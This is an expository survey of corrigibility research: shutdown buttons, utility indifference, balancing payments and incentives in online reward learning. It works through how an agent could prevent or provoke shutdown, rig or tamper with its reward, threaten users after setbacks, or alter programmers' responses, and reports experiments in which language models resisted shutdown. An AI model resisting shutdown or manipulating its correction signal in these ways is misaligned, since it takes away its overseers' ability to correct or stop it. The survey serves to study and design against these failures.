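# Incentives to manipulate the correction signal in shutdown-button and online reward-learning designs

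## Why a correction signal can become a target

An artificial agent observes its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue an objective. Designers rarely state the objective perfectly at first, so several proposed designs let people correct the agent while it runs. A *correction signal* is any event through which people change what the agent pursues, such as pressing a shutdown button, answering a question about what the agent should aim at, or sending it a new goal. An agent is *corrigible* if it cooperates with outside correction and neither prevents nor causes it.

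Corrigibility is hard to secure because the correction signal is part of the world the agent acts on. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes an early version of the problem, in which a person sits in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. The AI can still defect, but its plan must also include taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the person.

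### Utilities, rewards, policies and histories

Formal work on this problem uses four concepts, illustrated here with a parcel-delivery robot. A *history* is the sequence of the agent's actions and observations so far, such as turning left, seeing a closed door, turning back and seeing a corridor. A *policy* is a rule that gives the next action for every history, such as "after a closed door turn back, otherwise go on". A *reward function* assigns a number to a history, such as one point per parcel delivered minus a tenth of a point per minute. An *expected-utility maximiser* assigns a number, the utility, to each possible outcome and takes the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility. If each parcel is worth one unit, such a robot prefers a 90% chance of delivering ten parcels (expected utility 9) to delivering eight for certain.

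Work on shutdown buttons mostly uses utilities and work on machine learning mostly uses rewards. For present purposes the two do the same job.

### Learning the goal first, or learning it on the job

Good reward functions are hard to write by hand, so researchers often have a system learn one from people. The cleaner approach is to collect all the human feedback, fit a reward function to it, and freeze that function before training a policy to score well on it. However, there are practical reasons to learn the reward function and train the policy at the same time.

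Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of an agent playing Atari games or controlling a simulated robot. The people picked the better clip, a neural network learned to predict reward from their choices, and the agent trained on the predicted reward while new comparisons kept arriving. When the researchers gathered comparisons only at the start, the agent performed poorly because its changing policy reached situations that the early comparisons had not covered. On Pong, an agent trained this way sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long, repetitive volleys.

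Newer work on language models alternates between training the model and updating the reward for a similar reason. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained a model against a learned reward, collected feedback on its latest outputs from a stronger language model standing in for a human expert, updated the reward, and repeated the cycle. On planning alignment experiments, their best method matched training on the expert's scores while using a tenth as many expert judgements. Learning normally stops after release. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes the usual model as static, gaining nothing from its use, and proposes that models keep learning from deployment.

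When an agent learns its reward function while acting to maximise it, the feedback it learns from becomes something to optimise. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an envelope. Suppose an agent must maximise the reward function that someone wrote down and put in an envelope an hour ago. The agent can find out what the function is, but it cannot change it. Now suppose it must maximise whatever reward function the envelope will contain in an hour. The agent can write that function itself, and the one that is easiest to satisfy gives the highest score. It can therefore do well either by performing better against a standard or by lowering the standard. In online reward learning, a person's feedback sets the standard, so the agent can gain by influencing that feedback.

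An agent has an incentive to manipulate the correction signal when its objective also counts reward under later, corrected versions of the goal and its actions can influence whatever produces the corrections. On the second condition, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) write in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that tampering can occur when the agent acts in the same environment in which its rewards are computed. Online learning is the clearest case. They expect many of their results to carry over to training in separate phases, but they did not work that out. Interleaving alone does not create the incentive. In the Atari experiments, the training procedure credited each joystick move with reward under the current estimate, not with its effect on the next human comparison, so the agent could exploit mistakes in the learned reward but had no direct reason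 to steer the raters.

### The shutdown button in three steps

A shutdown button is the simplest correction signal because it has only two states. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) models it in three steps. First, the agent takes an action a₁. The programmers then either press the button or do not, and the agent makes an observation o that reveals which. Finally, the agent takes an action a₂, such as shutting down or carrying on.

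The agent maximises the expectation of a utility function U(a₁, o, a₂), so the model is easiest to solve from the end. For each first action and observation, the agent picks the a₂ with the highest utility; call it A₂(a₁, o). The best first action is then the one that maximises

Σₒ p(o ; a₁) · U(a₁, o, A₂(a₁, o)),

where p(o ; a₁) is the probability of observing o after taking a₁. The first action enters this sum twice. It affects the utility of each outcome, which is what the designers had in mind, and it also affects the probability that someone presses the button.

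The programmers have two utility functions to combine. *Normal utility*, U_N, is their first and possibly flawed attempt to state what they want. *Shutdown utility*, U_S, favours shutting down. The obvious combination is to use U_N when nobody presses the button and U_S when somebody does. In the simplest version, U_S equals a high constant if the agent shuts down after a press and a low constant if it does not. The agent shuts down at step three as long as the first constant is greater than the second, but its behaviour at step one depends on how high the first constant is.

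Some invented numbers make the point. Left in peace, the agent earns 10 units of normal utility, and there is an even chance that the programmers press the button. Preventing a press costs 1 unit of normal utility and lowers the chance to 10%. Causing one costs the same and raises the chance to 90%. The cost counts only if nobody presses the button, because after a press the agent receives the shutdown payoff instead. The expected utilities are:

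| Payoff for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Prevent a press | Cause a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | **8.3** | 2.7 |
| 10 | **10.0** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15.0 | 10.1 | **18.9** |

An agent has an incentive to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed when the payoff for a press is low, and to cause a press when the payoff is high. Soares and colleagues prove this in general. For any action that makes a press less likely, there is some payoff below which the agent prefers that action to leaving the button alone, even if the action otherwise reduces its utility. The same is true of any action that makes a press more likely, once the payoff is high enough.

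In the example, the agent has no incentive for either kind of manipulation while the shutdown payoff lies between 7.75 and 10.25. If manipulation lowers the agent's payoff by only 0.1 units, that safe range shrinks to roughly 9.78 to 10.03, which leaves the designers very little room for error. Even a shutdown payoff of exactly 10 does not stay right for long. If the agent's prospects improve, ordinary operation becomes worth more than shutdown, and the agent again has an incentive to prevent shutdown. A balancing payment is meant to solve this problem by adding a correction term that keeps the two branches equal as circumstances change.

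The problem does not depend on numerical utilities. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) considers an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one, where these choices affect only the chance of a press. If its preferences meet six conditions, the agent will reliably try to prevent a press when it prefers the unpressed outcome, and to cause one when it prefers the pressed outcome. Most of the conditions look mild, such as transitivity. The one most open to dispute is that the agent cares only about results, not about tampering with the button in itself.

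### What a good objective would have to do

Soares and colleagues set five requirements for the combined utility function:

1. It makes the agent shut down when someone presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It gives the agent no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise cause a press.
4. It makes the agent build other agents, including its own successors, only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands.
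5. In all other respects, it makes the agent maximise normal utility.

"Corrigibility" (2015) identified no utility function that met all five of its criteria for shutdown behavior. The fourth, which is easy to overlook, requires that any agents the system creates also obey shutdown commands. An agent that stops on command has not really shut down if software it wrote earlier is still operating heavy machinery.

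The third requirement has drawn the most dissent. An agent with a strong incentive to be off could be dangerous, not just useless, if it cannot reach its own button. People press the button when the agent misbehaves, so the agent has an incentive to misbehave, and Soares and colleagues warn that it might do deliberate harm to provoke a press. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, consider this problem less serious and defend building agents whose goal is to be shut down. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops the third requirement, arguing that encouraging shutdown may be desirable when an agent's own actions would lead to catastrophe. That argument is fair for an agent that alerts people to a real danger, but it does not cover an agent that creates the danger to get the button pressed.

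### Preventing, causing and changing the content

With a shutdown button, the agent can influence only whether the signal arrives. It can prevent the signal, for example, by disabling the button, hiding behaviour that would lead to a press, or talking people out of pressing it. It can also cause a press, for example by building a device to press the button or provoking someone into pressing it.

The agent can also influence the content of a richer signal. Armstrong and colleagues use the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as the goal. Banking will earn the child a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. The mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who maximises reward under whichever goal they adopt will therefore ask the mother. The child has chosen the goal by choosing whom to ask, even though nobody has lied or blocked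 an answer. A learning process that allows this is called *riggable*.

These kinds of influence can occur together. Everitt and colleagues describe a grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants it to collect diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the mistake. Stepping on certain tiles flips the reward for rocks or for diamonds between −1 and +1. The best policy for a standard reward maximiser is to make both rewards positive and collect everything. To do this, the agent uses the tiles to change its reward function and avoids the user, whose correction would undo the change.

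Discouraging one kind of influence often makes another worthwhile. In the table above, raising the shutdown payoff from 2 to 20 removes the agent's reason to prevent a press and gives it a reason to cause one. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) gives another example, in which an agent heads for a target across a tile that sometimes triggers a shutdown request, and a button elsewhere on the grid disables such requests. Without any intervention, the agent does best by walking straight to the target and refusing any request. If the designers penalise refusal, the agent makes a detour to the disabling button. If they reward acceptance instead, it loops back over the tile to trigger requests.

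### Why not simply penalise manipulation?

Soares and colleagues reject the natural patch, which is to keep the objective and subtract utility for deception, for blocking the button, for building agents without buttons and so on. Suppose an agent maximises U, but its programmers intended it to maximise a different function, U\*, and will replace U if they notice. The agent still scores higher on U if the programmers go on thinking that all is well. A penalty for deception discourages only actions that fit the penalty's definition of deception. The agent can still gain by influencing the programmers' beliefs in ways the definition doesn't cover, and a capable optimiser will search for one. Soares and colleagues object to the search itself, even if it will probably fail, because nobody should build a machine that looks for ways to harm its builders. They compare the penalty to fixing a toaster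 that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil. They think it is better to give the agent an objective under which it gains nothing from manipulation.

Thornley similarly finds two weaknesses in training an agent to be averse to manipulating the button. The aversion may be too narrow: an agent trained not to block a button may still use decoy buttons, threats or misleading arguments, or get another agent to do the blocking. The aversion may also be too weak. In the first row of the table, prevention is worth 2.3 units more than leaving the button alone, so a penalty of 5 would deter it. If undisturbed work becomes worth 100 units instead of 10, the advantage grows to 38.3 and the same penalty is no longer enough.

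A penalty may be enough for a weak agent. Soares and colleagues grant that simple agents are easy to shut down, and Thornley gives the example of MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which has no means of interfering with its operators. Hudson concedes that penalising both refusal and use of the disabling button would work on that small grid. But he argues that the approach fails where designers cannot list every way of preventing a signal, or where the agent notices one they missed.

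Thorstad also argues that a special aversion to tampering is necessary only if the agent would otherwise resist, and that this assumption needs its own defence. The evidence Thorstad reviews gives this point some support. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues told language models, partway through a set of maths problems, that continuing would trigger a shutdown. Three leading models from 2025 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. A prompt to comply cut this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, though Grok 4 still resisted in 72% of runs until a much more emphatic instruction cut the rate to 2%. In a follow-up, two DeepMind researchers eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to let the shutdown happen.

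Those results are encouraging about clear instructions, but they are weak evidence about penalties. The models had little at stake beyond a few maths problems, and the experiment did not test whether a model with much more to gain would look for a method the instruction didn't cover. A penalty works as long as it covers the manipulations available to the agent and is larger than what the agent could gain from them. Greater capability makes both conditions harder to meet, and the designers may not learn which one has failed until the agent has acted.

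## Paying an agent to be indifferent to its shutdown button

The button example left only a narrow range of safe shutdown payoffs, and two theorems by Soares and colleagues show what sets its limits. Building on Armstrong's earlier work, they use a balancing term that is recalculated for every action the agent might take.

### Two thresholds for a fixed payoff

In the naive design, the agent receives its normal utility if nobody presses the button. If somebody presses it, the agent receives a fixed utility c for shutting down.

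If shutting down were the agent's only concern, the size of the constant c would make no difference. An agent that gets 1 for shutting down and 0 for carrying on makes the same choices as one that gets 1,001 and 1,000, because adding a constant to every utility doesn't change how the agent ranks its options. The constant matters once designers combine U_S with U_N, because the agent then compares outcomes where the button is pressed with outcomes where it isn't.

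Suppose that leaving the button alone is worth w units of normal utility if nobody presses it, and that the chance of nobody pressing it is q. The expected utility of leaving it alone is

q·w + (1 − q)·c.

The agent now has a second action, which interferes with the button. This action reduces normal utility by k units and shifts the chance of a press by δ, where k and δ are both positive.

*Theorem 1.* If the second action makes a press less likely, the agent prefers that action to leaving the button alone whenever c is below some threshold.

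The proof is a subtraction. The preventing action has an expected utility of (q + δ)·(w − k) + (1 − q − δ)·c. Taking away the expected utility of leaving the button alone gives

δ·(w − k − c) − q·k.

The first term is the agent's gain from receiving w − k more often and c less often. The second is its loss from prevention in the cases where nobody would have pressed the button anyway. The agent prefers prevention exactly when the first term is larger, which means c < w − k − q·k/δ. However large the loss is, a low enough c meets this condition.

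*Theorem 2.* If the second action makes a press more likely, the agent prefers that action to leaving the button alone whenever c is above some threshold.

Soares and colleagues note only that this proof is symmetric to the first. Written out, the causing action has an expected utility of (q − δ)·(w − k) + (1 − q + δ)·c, which exceeds that of leaving the button alone by δ·(c − w + k) − q·k. This difference is positive exactly when c > w − k + q·k/δ.

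With the example's numbers (w = 10, q = 0.5, k = 1 and δ = 0.4), q·k/δ is 1.25, so the thresholds are 7.75 and 10.25. At a payoff of 7.75, leaving the button alone and preventing a press are both worth 8.875. At 10.25, leaving it alone and causing a press are both worth 10.125.

The safe range extends much further below 10 than above it because manipulation lowers the agent's utility only if nobody presses the button. An agent that prevents presses incurs this loss nine times in ten, but one that causes presses incurs it only one time in ten, so the loss hardly deters it.

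Cheaper manipulation narrows the range from both sides:

| Cost of manipulation | Agent prevents a press if c is below | Agent causes a press if c is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.75 | 10.25 |
| 0.5 | 8.875 | 10.125 |
| 0.1 | 9.775 | 10.025 |
| 0.01 | 9.9775 | 10.0025 |

As the cost approaches zero, both thresholds converge on 10, the value of undisturbed work. Soares and colleagues reach the same conclusion that a rough value of c may be enough when manipulation is hard, but c must be closer to the exact value as manipulation gets easier. This is a problem for designers because a more capable agent will probably find easier ways to manipulate, and may need only a sentence to talk someone out of pressing a button.

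For this simple case, Soares and colleagues suggest setting c to the highest normal utility the agent could obtain without a press, which is 10 in the example. Every action's expected utility is then an average of 10 and some number no greater than 10, so no action has a higher expected utility than leaving the button alone. But an action that makes a press certain also gets 10, however much it would reduce normal utility, because that loss counts only if the button isn't pressed.

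The theorems do not define manipulation. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent might take extra care to ensure a new subagent is corrigible, and so reassure the programmers that they don't need to press the button. This lowers the agent's normal utility and makes a press less likely, as in Theorem 1, but it is what the programmers would want. Other actions are manipulative without fitting either theorem.

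### When the agent's prospects change

With manipulation still reducing utility by 1 unit, c is safe between 2.25 below the value of undisturbed work and 0.25 above it. A payoff of c = 10 is therefore safe only while that work is worth between 9.75 and 12.25.

Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that starts out indifferent and then wins the lottery. If its work becomes worth 100 units, leaving the button alone yields an expected 55 and preventing a press yields 90.1. If bad luck instead lowers the work's value to 4, leaving the button alone yields 7 and causing a press yields 9.3. In *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, a web supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that rescaling the two utility functions to match can work for a single moment. After the next setback, the agent would try to cause a press. Even a momentary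 match may not be possible, since the designers may not know the agent's expected normal utility when they build it.

Prospects can also change in the designers' favour. Thorstad argues that a request to shut down is itself evidence, since people who ask an agent to stop have probably seen something wrong. An agent that takes the request seriously will think catastrophe more likely if it carries on, and may then want to shut down. Thorstad compares this to a dog that wants to eat what it has found in the street, but prefers to drop it once its owner says so. This effect can occur in the naive design. With a payoff of 2, the agent in the example prevents a press when its work is worth 10, but stops doing so if a warning convinces it that the work is worth less than 4.25.

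But the warning has to lower the agent's estimate of *normal* utility, which the programmers do not trust. If U_N counts only delivered parcels, the robot learns nothing about how many parcels it will deliver from a shout about a child in its path. Thorstad accepts that the argument does not cover agents that are badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them, and asks those who expect such agents to defend that expectation. That is a reasonable demand of anyone who uses the theorems to predict how real systems will behave, but it changes little for a designer. People want a shutdown button mainly for cases where U_N leaves out something important, and in those cases the agent may have no reason of its own to heed the warning.

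### Armstrong's adjustment

In the 2010 report about the AI and the person with the detonator, Armstrong had proposed a way to keep the two branches equal. The direct method would be to make the AI value destruction exactly as much as successful defection. But the designers would then have to know how much the AI valued defection, and if they knew that, they would simply set the value to zero or minus infinity. Armstrong wanted a method for designers who can access the AI's utility function, u, but cannot work out everything that follows from it.

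The method needs a random event X with two outcomes. If X = 1 the explosives go off, and if X = 0 they do not. The designers make X = 1 very likely. Next, sort all the possible worlds in which the event takes place into groups, so that the worlds in a group share the same history up to X. Call one such group E. It has two parts: E₁, where X = 1, and E₀, where X = 0. Write U(E₁) and U(E₀) for the average utility in each part, weighted by probability. The AI then maximises a new utility function v, which equals u everywhere except in the worlds where X = 1. There it is

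v = u − U(E₁) + U(E₀).

Suppose that after some history the AI expects an average of 10 units if the explosives fail and 2 if they go off. The adjustment adds 8 to every world in which they go off. If the explosion is equally likely to leave 1 unit or 3 units, those worlds now count as 9 and 11. The AI still prefers the world with 3 units to the world with 1, but their average is now 10, the same as if the explosives fail.

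Armstrong's proof of indifference follows the same steps. The average of u over E₁ is U(E₁), so subtracting U(E₁) and adding U(E₀) makes the average of v over E₁ equal to U(E₀), which is already the average of v over E₀. If p is the chance that X = 1, the value of the whole group is p·U(E₀) + (1 − p)·U(E₀), which equals U(E₀) whatever p is. Nothing the AI learns before X can change this, because the worlds in a group look identical until then, so any evidence rules out all of them or none. The AI therefore makes the same decisions before X whether the chance of an explosion is 1% or 99%.

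The adjustment has to treat each history separately, as an example from *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, a 2010 LessWrong discussion, shows. An AI values every outcome at 2, except destruction without a backup copy, which it values at 0. It thinks there is a 50% chance that it has a backup. If the designers balance only the overall averages, they add 1 to both kinds of destruction, which then count as 3 with a backup and 1 without. The AI is indifferent until it discovers that it has no backup. Destruction is then worth 1 and survival 2, so it has a reason to resist. Adding 0 with a backup and 2 without would have kept it indifferent in both cases.

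Armstrong's report recommends using a random event even though a person already controls the detonator. The event should be something like a quantum measurement or, failing that, a coin toss in a chaotic environment. One reason is that its probability, p, stays constant. If p is the same after every history, then balancing each history also balances any collection of histories, so the AI can begin with coarse groups and refine them later. People with a cruder understanding of the AI's utility function can also check that the averages match over whatever groups they can tell apart. The other reason is to avoid an undefined average. U(E₀) is an average over the worlds where X = 0, so if the AI worked out in advance that X = 0 was impossible, calculating it would mean dividing zero by zero.

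A third advantage, raised in the LessWrong discussion, is that an agent gains nothing by arranging to die if it loses a gamble. One commenter imagined an agent doing this with a lottery ticket, so that it survives only if it wins. If death is worth as much as the average survival, the agent seems to have secured the value of a winning ticket for certain. The reply was that Armstrong's adjustment compares only worlds with the same history up to X. An agent that loses the lottery can trigger the detonator, but it has already lost by the time the quantum event takes place, so the adjustment sets "lost and destroyed" equal to "lost and survived". This defence works only as long as the agent cannot influence the random event or tie it to anything else.

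Other objections in the discussion are harder to dismiss. Several commenters doubted that an advanced AI would have a separate utility function to edit. The reply was that designers can adjust a function without being able to tell whether they would like its consequences. That is true, but it does not show that the AI would have such a function. Another commenter observed that an AI that ignored the explosives would still take into account every other way of stopping it, and so would behave well until it could survive all of them. The idea's defender conceded that indifference to one device might make only a small difference.

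Armstrong also warned in his report that an AI that can rewrite itself might remove the adjustment. Applying the adjustment a second time changes nothing, so an AI that already has it should have no reason to remove it, but this is not guaranteed. For example, someone might threaten to destroy any AI that had the adjustment, or the AI might raise the value of defecting in worlds where X never happens.

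### A payment for every first action

Soares and colleagues use the same correction but attach it to the button itself. Their version also allows for more complicated kinds of shutdown. The agent's observation can contain more than whether somebody pressed the button, and shutdown utility can depend on the first action, for example on whether the agent built a successor that nobody can switch off. The combined utility function is

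U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_N(a₁, o, a₂) if nobody presses the button,

U(a₁, o, a₂) = U_S(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁) if somebody does.

The balancing payment f(a₁) is the difference between two expectations:

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press ; a₁] − E[U_S | press ; a₁].

The first part is a bonus equal to what the agent would have expected to earn had nobody pressed the button, which removes its reason to prevent a press. The second part is a penalty equal to what the agent expects to earn from shutting down, which removes its reason to cause a press. The bonus and the penalty are Armstrong's U(E₀) and U(E₁), with "no press" and "press" in place of the two outcomes of the random event.

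The payment can be calculated without circularity, even though it depends on the agent's second action and the agent chooses that action to maximise U, which includes the payment. The second action matters because the payment depends on how much shutdown utility the agent will earn after a press. But by the time the agent chooses a₂, it has already taken a₁, so f(a₁) is a fixed number that it receives whatever it does next. Adding the same number to every option doesn't change which option is best, so the second action after a press is the one that maximises U_S alone, and it can be found without knowing f. That action gives the expected shutdown utility, which gives the payment, which in turn gives the value of each first action.

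Theorem 3 follows at once.

*Theorem 3.* After a press, the agent chooses its second action exactly as an agent with utility function U_S would.

The payment therefore gives the agent no incentive to continue after somebody presses the button, so Soares and colleagues' first requirement holds. The next theorem concerns the first action, a₁. Here v_N(a₁) denotes E[U_N | no press ; a₁], the normal utility the agent expects from a₁ if nobody presses the button.

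*Theorem 4.* Of any two first actions, the agent prefers the one with the higher v_N.

The proof has two cases. If nobody presses the button, the agent's utility is U_N, and its expected value is v_N(a₁) by definition. If somebody presses it, the agent's expected utility is E[U_S | press ; a₁] + f(a₁). The penalty in f cancels E[U_S | press ; a₁] and leaves the bonus, which is also v_N(a₁). The agent's overall expected utility is a weighted average of these two equal values, so it is v_N(a₁) regardless of the probability of a press.

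With the payment added to the example, leaving the button alone has a v_N of 10, and each kind of manipulation has a v_N of 9.

| Payoff for shutting down | Payment if the agent left the button alone | Payment if it manipulated | Expected utility of leaving it alone | Expected utility of either manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 7 | **10** | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | −1 | **10** | 9 |
| 20 | −10 | −11 | **10** | 9 |

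The shutdown payoff no longer has to fall within a safe range, because the payment raises a low payoff and reduces a high one. If the agent loses only 0.01 units by manipulating the button, it gets 9.99 units instead of 10, so it still leaves the button alone. If its work becomes worth 100 units and manipulation uses up one unit, it gets 99 instead of 100. Under the naive design, an agent that provoked a press usually escaped the loss from manipulation. Now manipulation makes its payment one unit smaller, so it bears the full loss whether or not the button is pressed.

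The correcting term also exempts the agent from Thornley's more general theorem, which doesn't assume numerical utilities. One of the theorem's six conditions is that a preference between two prospects does not depend on what other options are available. Thornley notes that an agent with this kind of correcting term violates that condition. Such an agent values shutdown as much as a 10-unit job when that job is the alternative, and as much as a 100-unit job when the alternative is a 100-unit job.

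Theorem 4 provides indifference, which is weaker than respect for the button. If manipulation loses the agent nothing, all three actions are worth 10 and the agent has no reason to choose one over another. If manipulation brings a small benefit, the agent manipulates. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, gives the example of an AI that dismantles the button's machinery because it needs the raw materials. The AI is not opposed to the button, but it has no motive to protect it. Armstrong concludes that designers must combine indifference with more active measures.

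Theorem 4 also falls short of the requirement that the agent should never gain by preventing or causing a press. The theorem rules out accepting a lower v_N merely to change the probability of a press. But v_N is an average over the cases in which nobody presses the button, and the agent may be able to influence which cases those are, for example by building an arm that presses the button if a coin lands badly.

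### Acting as if nobody will ever press the button

The proof of Theorem 4 shows exactly how the agent behaves before it sees whether anyone has pressed the button. The agent's expected utility from a first action a₁ is E[U_N | no press ; a₁], which is what an agent that maximised normal utility would calculate if it were certain that nobody would press the button.

*Theorem 5.* The agent chooses its first action exactly as would an agent with utility function U_N that believed nobody would press the button. If nobody does press it, the agent also chooses its second action as an agent with utility function U_N would.

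The agent doesn't hold that belief. It may correctly predict a 99% chance that somebody will press the button, but this prediction doesn't affect its choice. Armstrong's 2015 paper presents this as the main attraction of the approach. People had sometimes suggested giving an AI the false belief that nobody would ever push its off button. Armstrong objects that "the button would never be pushed" is hard to define, and that planting false beliefs in a potential superintelligence could have unpredictable and dangerous effects. Changing the AI's values instead produces the same behaviour and leaves its beliefs accurate. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter proposed the false belief as a simpler equivalent. The replies were that the AI might work out that people had tampered with its beliefs, and that it would have to make sense of the supposedly impossible event after it happened.

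The 2015 paper also simplifies what the designers have to define. The button sends a signal along a wire, and a random event on the wire either lets the signal through or, very rarely, blocks it. The designers only have to adjust the AI's utility for that event, without describing a button press. If they reset the value of the worlds where the signal gets through to match that of the worlds where it is blocked, the AI acts as if the signal never gets through. If they do the reverse, it acts as if shutdown always works.

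Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, restate the 2015 payment as an algorithm and describe the agent as "effectively assuming that a shutdown instruction cannot occur". They also work out what else has to be true before such an agent is safe. They prove that it will obey in every situation that actually arises, and will be of net benefit to the person in charge, if four conditions hold:

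1. An agent that ignores the possibility of shutdown leaves the person *vigilant*, meaning that they ask for shutdown whenever carrying on would be worse for them than stopping.
2. Whatever first action such an agent takes, it can still shut down afterwards, along with any subagents it has created.
3. Both a shutdown request and its absence have some chance of occurring, whatever the agent does.
4. Shutting down is never harmful on average.

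The third condition avoids the division by zero that worried Armstrong, since the payment requires an expectation for each branch. The first two conditions matter most, and the payment guarantees neither. An agent that plans as if nobody will ask it to stop has no reason to keep people well informed in case they want to stop it, or to keep itself easy to stop.

Suppose a delivery robot can make a delivery worth 6 units this morning or wait and make one worth 10 this afternoon, and it knows that somebody will almost certainly shut it down at noon. With a balancing payment, it waits, because if it is shut down, the payment will make up for the missed afternoon delivery. The robot then loses nothing by its own accounting, but the people waiting for the parcel get neither delivery. Armstrong proves a similar result for an agent whose correction signal replaces one goal with another. The agent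 will put off an action whenever acting later would serve its present goal better, even if it knows that it will have a different goal by then and will never act.

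## How an indifferent agent still gains from influencing the button

An agent with a balancing term in its utility function can raise v_N, the normal utility it expects if nobody presses the button, by changing which outcomes lead to a press. Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss.

### The coin and the arm

Suppose the agent observes how a fair coin lands and whether the button is pressed. Normal utility is 10 for heads and 0 for tails, and the agent cannot affect the toss. It can either watch or build a tiny arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. Suppose also that the programmers press the button one time in five, however the coin lands.

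| First action | Heads, no press | Tails, no press | Heads, press | Tails, press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the coin | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Build the arm | 40% | 0% | 10% | 50% |

The agent calculates v_N using only the two no-press columns. If it watches, heads and tails are equally likely in those columns, so v_N = 0.5 · 10 + 0.5 · 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, the button goes unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so v_N = 1 · 10 + 0 · 0 = 10. The agent builds the arm because doing so gives the higher v_N.

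The agent gains from building the arm because of the payment. Suppose shutting down is worth 0 in shutdown utility. When the button goes down, an agent with the arm receives a payment of 10, the same as it gets for heads. It therefore scores 10 every time, although the coin still lands tails half the time and the agent now shuts down in 60% of cases instead of 20%. It would build the arm even if doing so reduced its normal utility by 4, since the remaining 6 is still more than the 5 it expects without the arm. This is consistent with Theorem 4, because the arm raises v_N.

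The mistake is to condition on "no press". Conditioning treats an event as evidence about everything connected with it, including things the event did not cause. Once the arm links the button to the coin, an unpressed button proves that the coin landed heads, even though it did not cause that result. Soares and colleagues compare this to evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by how good the outcome is likely to be given that the agent takes them, whether or not the actions cause it. The philosopher David Lewis criticised that theory as "an irrational policy of managing the news". *Managing the news* means acting in a way that raises a conditional expectation without improving the outcome.

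### Long shots, threats and good news

An indifferent agent may prefer a gamble however unlikely it is to succeed. Suppose the agent can do a safe job worth 10 units or take a gamble that yields 11 units one time in a thousand and otherwise nothing. The gamble's expected value is 0.011 units. But if the agent also builds a device that presses the button whenever the gamble fails, the button stays unpressed only when the gamble succeeds. The expected value given no press, v_N, is then 11, so the agent turns down the safe job. Soares and colleagues conclude that such an agent could take wild gambles and have itself shut down in all but the best outcomes.

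An agent that can't reach its button can get people to press it. It commits itself to doing something destructive whenever it has bad luck, so that the programmers press the button in exactly those cases. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a 2025 forum post, reprints the passage in which Yudkowsky and Soares describe the result as an agent that terrifies its user after every setback. In the three-step model, though, the agent has to set this up before the setback. If it calculated its compensation only after the coin landed tails, only tails cases would remain, and a press would gain it nothing. The danger comes from agents that can bind themselves in advance, for example by leaving a program running.

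Good news gives the agent the opposite incentive. Suppose somebody has already installed an arm that presses the button on heads. The cases without a press are now all tails, so v_N is 0, and the agent can raise it to 5 by removing the arm. Programmers can behave like that arm. Normal utility may be flawed, so a very high score may mean that the agent has found a loophole. For example, a delivery robot that scores a point for each parcel it logs might discover that it can log the same parcel a thousand times. If the programmers would press the button on seeing this, v_N leaves out the agent's highest-scoring outcome. Soares and colleagues point out that the agent then has an incentive to modify the programmers so that they no longer press the button in response. This seems the most serious of the perverse incentives in their paper, because the agent resists correction in just the cases that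 call for it.

### What an independent event fixes

The arm works because the agent can connect the press to the coin. Armstrong's own version ties the payment to the rare random event that blocks the signal on its way along the wire, which the agent is not supposed to be able to connect with anything. If that event is independent of the coin, a blocked signal gives no information about how the coin landed. An agent with the arm then expects 10 units in the 40% of cases with no press. In the other 60%, it plans as if the signal fails, and only a sixth of those cases are heads, so it expects 10/6 units. The total is 0.4 · 10 + 0.6 · 10/6 = 5, the same as if it only watched.

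Soares and colleagues mention that Armstrong's version of indifference still makes an agent behave as if its beliefs were wrong, so it accepts bad gambles. Suppose the signal fails once in a million presses, and the agent owns 100 units of money. The agent offers a stranger a bet and promises to get its own button pressed so that the bet counts. If the signal gets through, the agent pays the stranger 100. If the signal fails, the stranger pays the agent 1,000. The stranger is almost certain to gain. But the agent plans as if the signal will fail, so it values the bet at 1,000, and it loses all its money in 999,999 cases out of a million. The bet also gives the agent a reason to cause a press, which indifference was meant to prevent.

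### Counterfactual expectations

As another repair, Soares and colleagues suggest replacing the conditional expectation with a counterfactual one. The agent would estimate what would happen if something held the button up and left everything else alone, an intervention usually written do(no press), rather than what the world is probably like given that the button stayed up. They left the details to future work, and the calculation that follows is not from their paper.

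Holding the button up has no effect on a coin that has already landed, so with or without the arm, the chance of heads under do(no press) is one half and E[U_N | do(no press) ; a₁] is 5. If the designers use this value only in the bonus part of the payment, however, an agent with the arm still gets 10 in the 40% of cases where the coin lands heads and the button stays up, and it gets 5 after a press. Its expected payoff is 0.4 · 10 + 0.6 · 5 = 7, so the agent still gains from the arm. Although the arm no longer turns tails into heads, it lets the agent exchange a toss that has come up tails for the value of an average toss.

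| How the agent values its first action | Watch the coin | Build the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Original balancing payment | 5 | 10 |
| Counterfactual expectation in the bonus only | 5 | 7 |
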